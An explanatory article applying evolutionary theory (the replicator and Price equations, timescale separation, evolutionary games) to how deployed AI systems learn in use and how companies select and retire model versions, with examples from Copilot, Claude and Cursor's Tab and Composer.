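# How learning during deployment and selection between generations interact in populations of AI systems

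## Two ways a population of AI systems changes

A population of AI systems changes in two ways after release. Individual systems can learn while people use them, by picking up facts about their tasks, keeping notes, or undergoing further training on what happened. The set of systems in use also changes, because companies copy some versions to more users and retire others. Biology has the same two processes, learning within a lifetime and natural selection across generations, and biologists have argued for more than a century about how they affect each other. Much of their theory applies to AI, though parts of the comparison are inexact.

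The language models behind Copilot, a coding assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, are a useful example of a population of AI systems. In April 2026 GitHub's *Supported AI models in Copilot* listed 21 of them, including two fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models. Users can pick a model themselves or let the platform choose. When the platform chooses, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, it considers the difficulty of the task and the health and availability of each model, and sends simple work to cheaper models. A fast, cheap model can therefore take on a larger share of the work without any user asking for it. GitHub also removes models. On 31 July it announced that it would retire six on 1 September, and suggested Claude Opus 4.7 among the replacements for two of them (GitHub, 2026). Five weeks later it announced that Claude Opus 4.7 would itself be retired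 on 2 October (GitHub, 2026).

Meanwhile, the agents built on these models accumulate memory. An agent is a model plus the software that lets it read files, run commands and submit changes. In an example from GitHub (2026), an agent reviewing a code change finds that three files must always have the same version number. It stores that fact with pointers to the relevant lines, and the next agent to change one of the files reads the note, checks the lines and updates all three. In a randomized comparison with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had such memories and 83% when it did not. Both groups ran at the same time, so a newer, better model cannot easily explain the gap.

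### Learning in use

*Deployment learning* is any change in a system's behavior caused by its experience in use. It takes three forms, depending on whether the change is held in the context, in stored memory, or in the weights.

A model's context is the text it can read while it works, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier attempts. An agent that sees a test fail and tries something else has learned from its context. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes methods in which an agent writes a critique of its failed attempt and consults it on the next one, within a single task and without changing the model's parameters. This learning is lost when the session ends unless something saves it.

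Stored memory does the saving. In the design that *Memento-Skills* (2026) presents, the agent fetches a relevant skill from an outside library, carries it out through the language model, and then rewrites the library in light of the result. The model itself stays frozen. It may seem odd that an unchanged model can behave differently from one week to the next, but the agent's behavior depends on the model and the retrieved material together. Write $M$ for the memory, $\mu(c \mid s, M)$ for the chance that the agent retrieves case $c$ in situation $s$, and $p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$ for the chance that the model then takes action $a$. The agent's overall chance of taking that action is

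$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_c \mu(c \mid s, M)\, p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c).$$

A change in $M$ changes $\pi$, while $p_{\text{LLM}}$ stays exactly as it was.

The effect can be large. *Learning on the Job* (2026) paired a frozen agent with a memory of verdicts on its past work and of later corrections. Using Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could search a fixed store of documents but not add to it. With memory, the agent also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

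Weight updates, the third form, change the model itself. The weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and an operator can train them further on data from the model's use. In some designs covered in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, the agent can do this itself. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared context and weight updates under the same protocol. Its findings suggest that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve how an agent uses the experience it has kept, which is a reason to study context and weight updates together.

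Researchers classify learning during deployment in different ways. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses the same three-way division. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts only updates to the weights or to lasting state outside the model, which excludes learning that ends with the session. *Memento-Skills* uses "deployment-time learning" only for memory around a frozen model. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also describes the spread of learning from the weights to memory, skills and protocols outside them. The categories overlap in practice too. Copilot's stored memories, for example, reach the model as text in its prompt, so they act through the context. How a learned change matters for evolution depends on how long it lasts and whether a copy or successor of the system inherits it.

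### Generations, lineages and the biological comparison

Most of the terms for the second kind of change come from biology. A *generation* is one round of replacement, in which operators copy or release some versions and retire others. *Selection* is the change in a population's make-up that results when operators copy or keep some versions more than others. A *lineage* is a version and the versions derived from it. Copilot's model list contains two small lineages. Raptor mini is a fine-tuned GPT-5 mini, and Goldeneye is a fine-tuned GPT-5.1-Codex. Goldeneye was still available in April 2026, after GitHub had retired GPT-5.1-Codex.

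*Innate behavior* is what a system does at release, before any deployment learning, and *learned behavior* is what it does after that learning. Whatever a model acquires in training before release counts as innate because every copy starts with it, even though in everyday speech it would be called learned.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, compare a transformer to the water flea *Daphnia*. When a water flea detects chemicals released by predators, it grows a protective helmet and a tail spine; a genetically identical flea that detects none grows neither. Biologists call this *plasticity*, the capacity of one inherited design to behave or develop differently in different conditions. Learning is one form of it. The transformer's fixed weights correspond to the flea's genes, and the prompt corresponds to the chemical cue. Ku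 and colleagues treat all learning in the weights as evolution, which suits their subject, the training of a model. But by the definition above, a weight update that comes from a system's own experience in use counts as learning, and it becomes part of evolution only if later versions inherit it.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) similarly match heritable characteristics with inherited model or agent configurations, and the reproductive cycle with a cycle of improvement. The table lists the terms and the main weakness of each match.

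| AI systems | Closest biological term | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, instructions and tools at release | Genotype | Developers can edit any part directly |
| Innate behavior | Behavior before experience | It already contains the results of training |
| Deployment learning | Learning, a form of plasticity | Several systems can share one memory |
| Learned behavior | Phenotype after experience | One version can behave differently for each user |
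| Generation | Reproductive cycle | Old and new versions overlap, and companies set the dates |
| Selection | Natural selection or breeding | Price and company policy count as well as performance |
| Lineage | Line of descent | A version can draw on several ancestors |

The first difference from biological evolution is in copying. A copy of a model is the same file, bit for bit, whereas sexual reproduction reshuffles genes and even organisms that clone themselves mutate. Exact copying simplifies selection among AI versions in one way, since a successful version can spread to a million users without changing as it is copied. But copying alone never produces new variation for selection to act on.

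The individual is harder to identify. An animal has one body and one life, while a single model serves many users at once, in sessions that each have their own context. Copilot complicates this further because GitHub attaches facts about a code repository to the repository, where different Copilot agents can use them, and attaches personal preferences to the user. Unused entries expire after 28 days. This arrangement doesn't tie a memory to the model that wrote it, so a model from an unrelated lineage can use the memory after the original model is gone. Anyone who wants to measure selection in such a population first has to decide whether to count users, sessions, repositories or tasks, because the choice can change which version appears more successful.

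Finally, developers write, train and test new variants with a purpose, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they will help. In some experiments, AI agents now do part of this work. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code, evaluate the results and keep the changes that succeed. Copilot's retirements are also company decisions, so the process looks more like selective breeding than evolution in the wild. Whether it counts as natural selection is disputed, but the arithmetic below holds either way, because it depends only on how many copies each version leaves.

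### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which the success of each type can depend on what the others do. Its standard description of selection is the replicator equation, which *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025) gives in the form

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_i x_i f_i.$$

The share $x_i$ of version $i$ in a population of AI systems grows in proportion to $x_i$ and to the amount by which the version's fitness $f_i$ (how fast its copies multiply) exceeds the population's average fitness $\bar f$. A version with below-average fitness loses share even if its number of users is rising, because the rest of the population is growing faster.

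A type's fitness can depend on how common each type is. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2018) writes the fitness of type $i$ as $(Ax)_i$, where the matrix $A$ holds the payoff each type gets from meeting every type, including its own, and $x$ lists the types' shares of the population. For example, a coding agent with its own conventions for naming files might do well in a codebase where most other agents follow the same conventions and badly where few do, so its fitness would rise with its share.

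The equation is simple because it assumes that every offspring inherits its parent's strategy unchanged and that no new strategy ever appears, so a version with a share of zero stays at zero. The first assumption fits exact copying very well, and the second fits the interval between releases. But the equation has no obvious place for an agent that changes its behavior during use. A modeler can add "learner" as another type with its own fitness, but that leaves out how the learner's behavior changes from month to month and any change that its successors inherit.

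### The Price equation

The equation that George Price published in the early 1970s makes room for such changes. It concerns the average of some trait in a population and splits the change in that average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let $q_i$ be the share of version $i$ before a round of replacement, $z_i$ its trait value, and $w_i$ the number of copies it leaves for each copy it had. Afterwards, the share of the new population that descends from version $i$ is

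$$q_i' = q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average number of copies left. This is the step-by-step counterpart of the replicator equation. If $z_i'$ is the average trait value among the descendants of version $i$, the change in the population's average is

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i.$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_i q_i' z_i$ separates this into two sums:

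$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i (\Delta q_i)\, z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(\Delta z_i).$$

The first sum is the selection term: trait values stay fixed and shares move. The second is the transmission term, in which descendants differ from their ancestors. The more familiar form of the equation says the same in statistical notation:

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

The covariance is positive when versions with more of the trait leave more copies, and $\mathrm{E}$ denotes an average over the original population.

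Suppose the trait is how often a coding agent runs a project's tests before it submits a change. Two versions have equal shares. At release version A does so 0.2 of the time and version B 0.6 of the time, so the average is 0.4. In the next round each copy of A leaves 1 copy and each copy of B leaves 3. The average number left is 2, so A's share falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and B's rises to 0.75. Selection alone therefore changes the average by

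$$(-0.25)(0.2) + (0.25)(0.6) = 0.1,$$

from 0.4 to 0.5. Neither version has changed its behavior at all.

Now suppose that in use both versions learned to run the tests a little more often, by 0.1, and that their successors start with the improvement. The transmission term is

$$(0.25)(0.1) + (0.75)(0.1) = 0.1,$$

and the average at the start of the next generation is 0.6. If the successors did not inherit the change (because it sat in a context that vanished, say), $\Delta z$ would be zero and the new generation would start at 0.5, however well its predecessors had behaved by the end of their time in use.

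As Frank stresses, the second term covers everything beyond selection, and learning is only one possible cause. A developer who rewrites the agent's instructions between releases would produce the same 0.1, so the number alone is not evidence of inherited learning. The term $q_i'$ is the share of the new population descended from version $i$, whatever those descendants are now like. Frank allows a descendant to have several ancestors, each credited with a fraction of it. This is useful for AI systems because one version may take its weights from one predecessor and its memory from another, although someone still has to choose the fractions.

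Critics have called the equation empty. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it the equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who liken it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is an identity, and had used the word "tautology" himself, but replies that rewriting a quantity in an equivalent form is often how mathematics becomes useful. Both sides have a point. With complete records of a population before and after a round of replacement, an analyst could compute the two terms exactly. To forecast the next ten rounds, the analyst would also need to know what determines $w$ and $\Delta z$, which the equation does not specify.

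In the worked example those numbers were given, but in a real population each depends on the other. Users and companies judge an agent by what it does after it has learned, so learning affects which versions leave 3 copies and which leave 1. Selection also affects how much learning counts, because the transmission term contains $w$, which gives a lesson more weight in a lineage that spreads. The term would have been 0.075 if only version B had learned its 0.1, and 0.025 if only A had.

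Lo and Zhao's model makes the dependence easy to see. It has one lineage that already behaves in the best way for its environment, with population share $q$, and another that does not. If $p$ is the best behavior, $f$ the behavior of the second lineage and $\bar f$ now the population's average behavior, then

$$\bar f - p = (1 - q)(f - p).$$

Selection shrinks the first factor and inherited learning shrinks the second. Because the two factors multiply, the further benefit of either process depends on how much the other has already shrunk its factor. Each process is easy enough to study while the other is held fixed, but it is harder to work out what happens to a population when both operate at once.

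## Timescale separation and what happens when it fails

Modelers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming *timescale separation*, which means that one process is so much faster than the other that it settles before the other has changed noticeably. The fast variable is the quantity that settles, and the slow variable is the other one.

Suppose $y$ measures what the agents now in use have learned, and $x$ is the share of the population that belongs to version A. If learning is the fast process, the two change according to

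$$\frac{dy}{dt} = h(x, y), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \varepsilon\, g(x, y),$$

where the small number $\varepsilon$ makes $x$ slow. While $y$ settles, $x$ barely moves. The modeler can therefore treat $x$ as constant, find the value $y^*(x)$ at which learning comes to rest, and put it into the second equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \varepsilon\, g(x, y^*(x)).$$

The slow variable now responds only to the value at which the fast one settles, so the path learning took to reach that value no longer matters.

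When learning is faster than selection, a modeler can give every version the payoff it earns once it has finished learning. When selection is faster, the modeler can treat behavior as fixed, because one version takes over before any of them has learned much.

Models of how learning evolves usually assume that selection is slow compared with learning. In *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* (Sandholm, 2001), players quickly learn to act on their preferences while natural selection slowly reshapes those preferences. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) makes the same assumption about a different trait, a player's sensitivity to payoff differences when deciding whether to switch strategy. Two players with fixed sensitivities repeatedly revise their strategies, and their long-run average payoffs determine which sensitivities spread.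 In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, sensitivity usually rises without limit. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other shoveled but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck. In one version of this game, sensitivity stops rising at 5.58. The players never stop switching strategies, but the share of time they spend in each outcome settles, which is enough to define their long-run average payoffs.

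### How long a learner must last

A small example shows how the assumption fails. A fixed agent earns 3 per period for as long as it is in use. A learner starts at 1 and approaches 5, so that after $t$ periods it earns

$$p(t) = 5 - 4e^{-t/\tau}.$$

The time constant $\tau$ sets the speed of learning: after each further $\tau$ periods, the remaining gap to 5 is about 37% of what it was. Suppose operators replace every copy after $T$ periods and each new copy starts again at 1. The learner's average payoff over its lifetime is

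$$\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(5 - 4e^{-t/\tau}\right)dt = 5 - \frac{4\tau}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/\tau}\right).$$

Writing $u = T/\tau$, the learner beats the fixed agent when $\bar p > 3$, which rearranges to

$$1 - e^{-u} < \frac{u}{2}.$$

The two sides are equal at $u \approx 1.59$, so the learner does better overall only if its lifetime exceeds about 1.6 time constants. Its current performance matches the fixed agent's at $t = \tau \ln 2 \approx 0.69\tau$, but it needs about another $0.9\tau$ to make up its early losses.

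If $\tau$ is ten weeks and operators replace agents every twenty weeks, the learner averages 3.27 and spreads. If they replace agents every ten weeks, it averages 2.47 and dies out. Faster turnover alone reverses selection between the learner and the fixed agent. Neither shortcut can show this reversal, because the slow-selection comparison is always 5 with 3, which favors the learner, and the fast-selection comparison is always 1 with 3, which favors the fixed agent.

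Whether the learner is safe depends on how its learning time compares with the life of a single copy. Slow change in the population is not enough to protect it. Selection can be slow simply because payoffs have little influence on which versions operators copy. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) shows that weakening selection in this way multiplies the right-hand side of the replicator equation by a small constant, which only stretches time. A learner that operators replace every ten weeks would still lose, but over more generations.

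The fast-slow equations lead to the same conclusion if they include turnover. Suppose operators retire copies at random, at an average age of $T$, and let $y$ be the average payoff among all learners in use. Learning pulls $y$ toward 5, and the arrival of novices pulls it toward 1:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{5 - y}{\tau} - \frac{y - 1}{T}, \qquad y^* = 5 - \frac{4\tau}{T + \tau}.$$

$y$ settles at $y^*$ rather than 5, however weak selection is. The learner now wins when $T$ exceeds $\tau$, a lower threshold than 1.6, because random retirement leaves some copies in use far longer than average, and those copies earn close to 5.

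The payoffs in this example depend only on age. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found a similar reversal among learners that play against each other. In their donation game, a player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other player 2. Selfish learners adopt a change of strategy only if it raises their own payoff. The competing fairness rule accepts changes that raise the pair's total payoff or, when one player is well ahead, changes that narrow the gap. The simulations gave each pair $n$ learning steps, or chances to revise their strategies, and then used the resulting payoffs in the replicator equation. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning won from any starting mix. With somewhat more, either rule could win if it was common enough at the start. After about 60 steps, the fairness rule took over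 even from a small initial share. The simulations counted only the payoffs after $n$ steps and left out losses during learning, so using a lifetime average like the one above would probably move the switch to a larger $n$.

A model that assumes learning is complete can be useful before learning has finished. *Nonlinear learning and learning advantages in evolutionary games* (2018) applies the replicator equation to players whose competence rises along an S-shaped curve. Above a certain level of competence, short of perfection, selection behaves qualitatively as it would among fully competent players. How soon the assumption becomes safe therefore depends on when learners pass that level.

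### When selection acts after only a few interactions

Even when no individual learns, fast selection can favor the strategy that earns less on average, because a few interactions may not reflect a strategy's average payoff. *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006) models a population of $N = 100$ individuals, each with one of two fixed strategies. In every round, $s$ randomly drawn pairs play a game, one pair after another. One individual then reproduces, with probability proportional to its payoff from that round, and its copy replaces a randomly chosen individual. Payoffs reset to zero before the next round.

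With $s = 1$, selection acts after every game. As $s$ grows, each strategy's payoff approaches what it would earn if everyone played everyone, which is what the replicator equation assumes. Roca and colleagues varied $s$ in three games. In the Harmony game, strategy 1 is better whatever the other player does. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by cooperating to catch a stag (strategy 1), but hunting hare alone (strategy 2) is safer. In the Snowdrift game, strategy 1 is to shovel.

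| Game | Payoff to 1 against 1, 1 against 2, 2 against 1, 2 against 2 | Large $s$ | Small $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 1, 0.25, 0.75, 0.01 | Strategy 1 takes over from almost any start | Strategy 2 takes over unless nearly everyone starts with 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 1, 0.01, 0.8, 0.2 | Strategy 1 takes over if it starts above about 49% | Strategy 1 needs a larger start; at $s = 1$ strategy 2 wins |
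| Snowdrift | 1, 0.2, 1.8, 0.01 | A mix with about 19% strategy 1 lasts a long time | At $s = 5$ the mix no longer lasts and strategy 2 takes over |

The Harmony result is the strangest, since strategy 2 earns less against either opponent. At $s = 1$ only the two individuals who have just played have any payoff, so one of them must reproduce. If both use strategy 1, the new copy will use strategy 1, whether they earned 1 each or 0.01 each. Likewise, two players of strategy 2 can only add another copy of strategy 2. The payoffs affect the outcome only in a mixed pair, where strategy 2 has earned 0.75 and strategy 1 has earned 0.25. Strategy 2 therefore reproduces with probability

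$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25} = 0.75.$$

In a large, evenly split population, a quarter of pairs both play strategy 1, a quarter both play strategy 2, and half are mixed. Strategy 1 reproduces with probability $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.375$. With very many games per round, the probability would be about 0.62, because strategy 1's high payoff against itself would count in full.

More generally, let $b$ be what strategy 1 earns against strategy 2, and $c$ what strategy 2 earns against strategy 1. In a large population with a share $x$ of strategy 1, the expected change in the number of strategy 1 players per round is

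$$x(1 - x)\,\frac{b - c}{b + c}.$$

The payoff each strategy earns against itself no longer appears. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), a longer review, derives an approximation for the chance that each strategy eventually takes over. For the Harmony payoffs, it implies that a single player of strategy 2 among 99 players of strategy 1 has about a one in three chance of taking over the population.

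The value of $s$ at which the usual results return depends on the game. About 10 games per round were enough in the Harmony game, but the Stag Hunt needed about 100. In the Snowdrift game, any finite population eventually ends up with one strategy, so the useful measure is how long a mixture lasts. At $s = 100$ the population stayed near the 19% mix for a long time, and at $s = 10$ it hovered at a lower share of strategy 1. Roca and colleagues examined all twelve distinct symmetric two-player, two-strategy games and found that in each, rapid selection tends to favor the strategy that earns more against the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this only strengthens defection, which would have won anyway.

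Small $s$ also shrinks the effective population, which alone could explain the odd results. If only two individuals out of a hundred have played, the other 98 have no chance of reproducing. To test this explanation, Roca and colleagues gave everyone some background fitness, a chance of reproducing that doesn't depend on the game. When the background contributed a tenth as much fitness as the game, the Stag Hunt results hardly changed. When the two contributed about equally, the Stag Hunt boundary shifted less, but still clearly. When the background contributed ten times as much as the game, reproduction became close to random for every $s$.

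The test answers the objection for the Stag Hunt, but background fitness matters more in the extreme case of $s = 1$. It lets individuals who did not play reproduce, so two players of strategy 1 who earn 2 between them now compete with the rest of the population and improve their strategy's odds. In an evenly split Harmony population, adding background fitness that contributes as much as the game raises strategy 1's chance of reproducing from 0.375 to about 0.52. The rule that only payoffs against the other type matter is therefore strictly true only without background fitness.

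### What carries over to learning

Roca and colleagues varied the speed of interaction relative to selection. Their model shows that fitness calculated from long-run average payoffs can predict the wrong winner when selection acts on a short record. Their individuals never learn, so the model is not evidence about how quickly learners must learn. The learner in the earlier example also has a short record, but that record is misleading because it covers mostly the learner's worst periods, whereas a fixed strategy's record is misleading when it contains only a few games against unrepresentative opponents.

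The particular values of $s$ don't carry over either. An individual in the model survives for $N$ rounds on average and plays $2s/N$ games per round, so it plays about $2s$ games in its lifetime. But selection depends only on the current round, because payoffs reset to zero each round. A company that judged coding agents on their full history would be running a different process, even with the same number of tasks per agent.

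Hauert and Miękisz also show that few interactions need not matter at all. If each individual in a very large population plays $k$ randomly chosen partners, its expected payoff is the same for every $k$. Small $k$ makes individual payoffs noisier, but the noise averages out across the population. The picture changes when individuals play against the same rivals they compete with for reproduction. With $k = 1$ the replicator equation for two strategies becomes

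$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1 - x)(b - c),$$

which again contains only the payoffs against the other type. With larger $k$ the effect fades. In a Stag Hunt where a hare is worth half a stag, cooperation needs a starting share of 50% when rivals do not play each other, and 67% when each individual plays four games, one of them against its rival. A head-to-head contest between two AI agents, after which the operator copies the winner, has this overlap between interaction and competition. A trial that gives two versions to separate groups of users does not.

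A more recent model also shows that the number of interactions can be unimportant. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), individuals compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model, who in a large population is unlikely to have been one of their opponents. Raising the number of co-players each individual chooses from 1 to 100 made essentially no difference. The effect of fast selection also varies in direction. The 2009 review by Roca and colleagues describes earlier work in economics in which a single random match per round led a population to the efficient outcome in coordination games like the Stag Hunt, the opposite of their own result. Later work found that the outcome depended on population size and mutation. Fast selection can clearly change which strategy wins, but it does not consistently favor worse ones.

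In models of learning agents, the speed of interaction relative to learning also matters. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) derives smooth equations for reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behavior according to reward, by assuming infinitely many interactions before each adjustment. Using those equations in a model of slow selection assumes that interaction is much faster than learning, and learning much faster than selection. An agent that rewrites its notes after a single failed task violates the first assumption, even if it remains in use for years.

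### When the separated approximation is justified

Tikhonov's theorem is the basic result for differential equations. *When can a population spreading across sink habitats persist?* (2023) explains that the fast variable quickly moves close to its settled value, after which the full system follows the simplified equation. The approximation holds for the slow variable throughout, and for the fast variable after a short initial period. Under Fenichel's theorem, which *Computational singular perturbation method for nonstandard slow-fast systems* (2019) states in full, the true slow motion also lies within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ of the settled values. *Are the better cooperators dormant or quiescent?* (2019) applies this kind of reasoning to an evolutionary game, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of selection.

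In many physical systems the initial layer occurs once, so a modeler can ignore it. In a population of learners that start afresh, every new copy goes through its own. In the earlier example, this lowers the learner's average payoff by up to $4\tau/T$, which shrinks toward zero as lifetimes grow. But a small reduction is enough to reverse a close contest. If the fixed agent earned 4.9 instead of 3, the learner would need a lifetime of about 40 time constants to win. With a lifetime of ten time constants, it would average 4.6 and lose, although most people would call its learning fast.

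Fenichel's theorem also requires normal hyperbolicity, which *Accuracy versus Predominance* (2025) states in terms of eigenvalues. For learning, this means roughly that small disturbances die away at a rate that never drops to zero at any settled state. Where the rate approaches zero, learning becomes as slow as selection, however fast it is elsewhere. The condition can fail in only part of a model. In the network game of *Evolutionary dynamics under periodic switching of update rules on regular networks* (2023), the settled states form two pieces, and the condition fails at the one that consists of the single point where everyone cooperates.

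Real populations are finite, and chance affects who reproduces. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (Lessard, 2024) reviews theorems for this case. In 1980, Stewart Ethier and Thomas Nagylaki published one set of conditions that applies as the population grows and the strength of selection shrinks in proportion. If strategy frequencies are held constant, the fast process must converge to the same equilibrium from every starting point. Migration between local groups meets this requirement. In the limit, the groups behave like one mixed population whose payoffs are weighted averages of the local ones.

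Convergence can be hard to prove even for simple processes. Lessard discusses games in which partners can leave each other and form new pairs. With two strategies, researchers have checked the conditions. With more than two, they have proved convergence for a continuous-time model, but convergence for the discrete-time version was still an open problem in 2024.

The opposite simplification, which treats selection as fast and migration as slow, can also be made rigorous. If migration is rare enough, one strategy takes over each local group before the next migrant arrives. The population then jumps between states in which each group has a single strategy, at rates that depend on each strategy's chance of taking over an isolated group.

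The fast processes in Lessard's review are ones such as migration and changes of partner, so the theorems do not establish that the same results hold when the fast process is learning. *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2014) partly addresses this gap. It builds analytical models of how learning rules evolve using stochastic approximation, a method that replaces a noisy learning process with its average motion. A modeler still has to check that the average motion settles, because it may not. *Stability of Evolutionary Dynamics on Time Scales* (Harper and Fryer, 2012) describes a population playing rock-paper-scissors in which everyone switches at once to the best reply to what the others are doing. This population cycles forever among the three pure strategies, but it can converge on an even mixture of them if a smaller and smaller fraction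 switches at each step.

Learning may also have more than one possible endpoint. In that case $y^*(x)$ has several values, and the slow equation does not determine which to use. When McAvoy and colleagues started pairs of selfish learners from random strategies in the donation game, about 6% ended in mutual cooperation and most of the rest in mutual defection. They could still calculate an expected payoff by averaging over many runs, but that average depends on the learners' starting strategies. Selection therefore responds to innate behavior even when every learner has finished learning.

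## How fast deployed systems learn and how fast they are replaced

Whether timescale separation applies to deployed AI systems depends on how long learning and replacement take. Companies publish when they release and retire models, and a few also publish how often they update a model based on its use. These intervals range from minutes to years, and learning is not always faster than replacement.

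### Published timescales

Learning in context often lasts only minutes for coding agents. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that three combinations of agent and model took an average of 6.7 to 17.7 minutes per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Stored memory can form almost as quickly, but it lasts much longer. Anthropic's Claude now writes memories during a conversation, whereas an older version compiled a summary every 24 hours, according to the third-party site mythos.one. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer memory system meant for "multi-year time horizons".

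The best-documented case of weight updates is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents. SpaceX bought its parent company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Before the sale, Cursor described how it trained two models on users' reactions: Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that one round of updating Tab took 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing a new version of Composer as often as every five hours.

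Developers replace named models over weeks and months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each active model an earliest retirement date, which appears to fall one year after release. If so, Anthropic released five Claude Opus models between February and September 2026, at intervals of 6 to 10 weeks. Its Opus and Sonnet models dated 2025 have lasted, or are due to last, 12 to 15 months. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, each 16 to 17 months after the version's date.

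| Process | System | Published or derived figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in context | Coding agents, one task | 6.7 to 17.7 minutes on average | *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* |
| Writing to memory | Claude | During the conversation; formerly every 24 hours | mythos.one |
| Keeping memory | Copilot, unused entries | 28 days | GitHub |
| Keeping memory | ChatGPT | Several years | OpenAI |
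| Weight updates from use | Cursor Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| Weight updates from use | Composer | As often as every 5 hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| Named releases | Claude Opus, 2026 | Every 6 to 10 weeks | Anthropic |
| Time to retirement | Claude Opus and Sonnet, 2025 | 12 to 15 months | Anthropic |
| Time to retirement | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 16 to 17 months | OpenAI |

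A model's lifetime also depends on the platform. Anthropic will keep Claude Opus 4.7 available until at least April 2027, but GitHub scheduled its removal from Copilot for October 2026, less than six months after the model's release. Developers can also change a model without renaming it. OpenAI did this on 28 May 2026, when it changed how GPT-5.5 Instant writes, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

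These dates don't measure the speed of selection. Anthropic lists 16 active models, and customers can move work among them at any time. A platform that routes requests automatically could change a model's share within hours. Retirement only sets a deadline by which that share must reach zero. The replicator equation rules out a return from zero, but a retired model may come back because Anthropic preserves its weights and hopes to offer retired models publicly again.

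### Tab: learning through replacement

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which amounts to more than 400 million requests a day. Each time, the model either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of

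$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25.$$

Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The training method is called policy gradient. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the chance that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $R(s, a)$ be the reward. The method changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathrm{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s, a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

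where $J$ is the average reward. The average runs over actions that the *current* model takes. After one update, all the recorded acceptances and rejections belong to the previous model, so Cursor has to give the new one to users before it can calculate the next step. Each step of learning requires a round of replacement. At the rate Cursor reported, Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests in the time one step takes.

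Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Users mainly gained fewer interruptions from suggestions they would have rejected.

### Composer and its two loopholes

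Composer's cycle uses longer interactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) from sessions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights). It converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new checkpoint. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers (Cursor Research Team, 2026, *Composer 2 Technical Report*). Cursor deploys the checkpoint if the tests show no significant regression.

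The company also ran A/B tests on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and that latency fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it's hard to judge how reliable the two smaller differences are.

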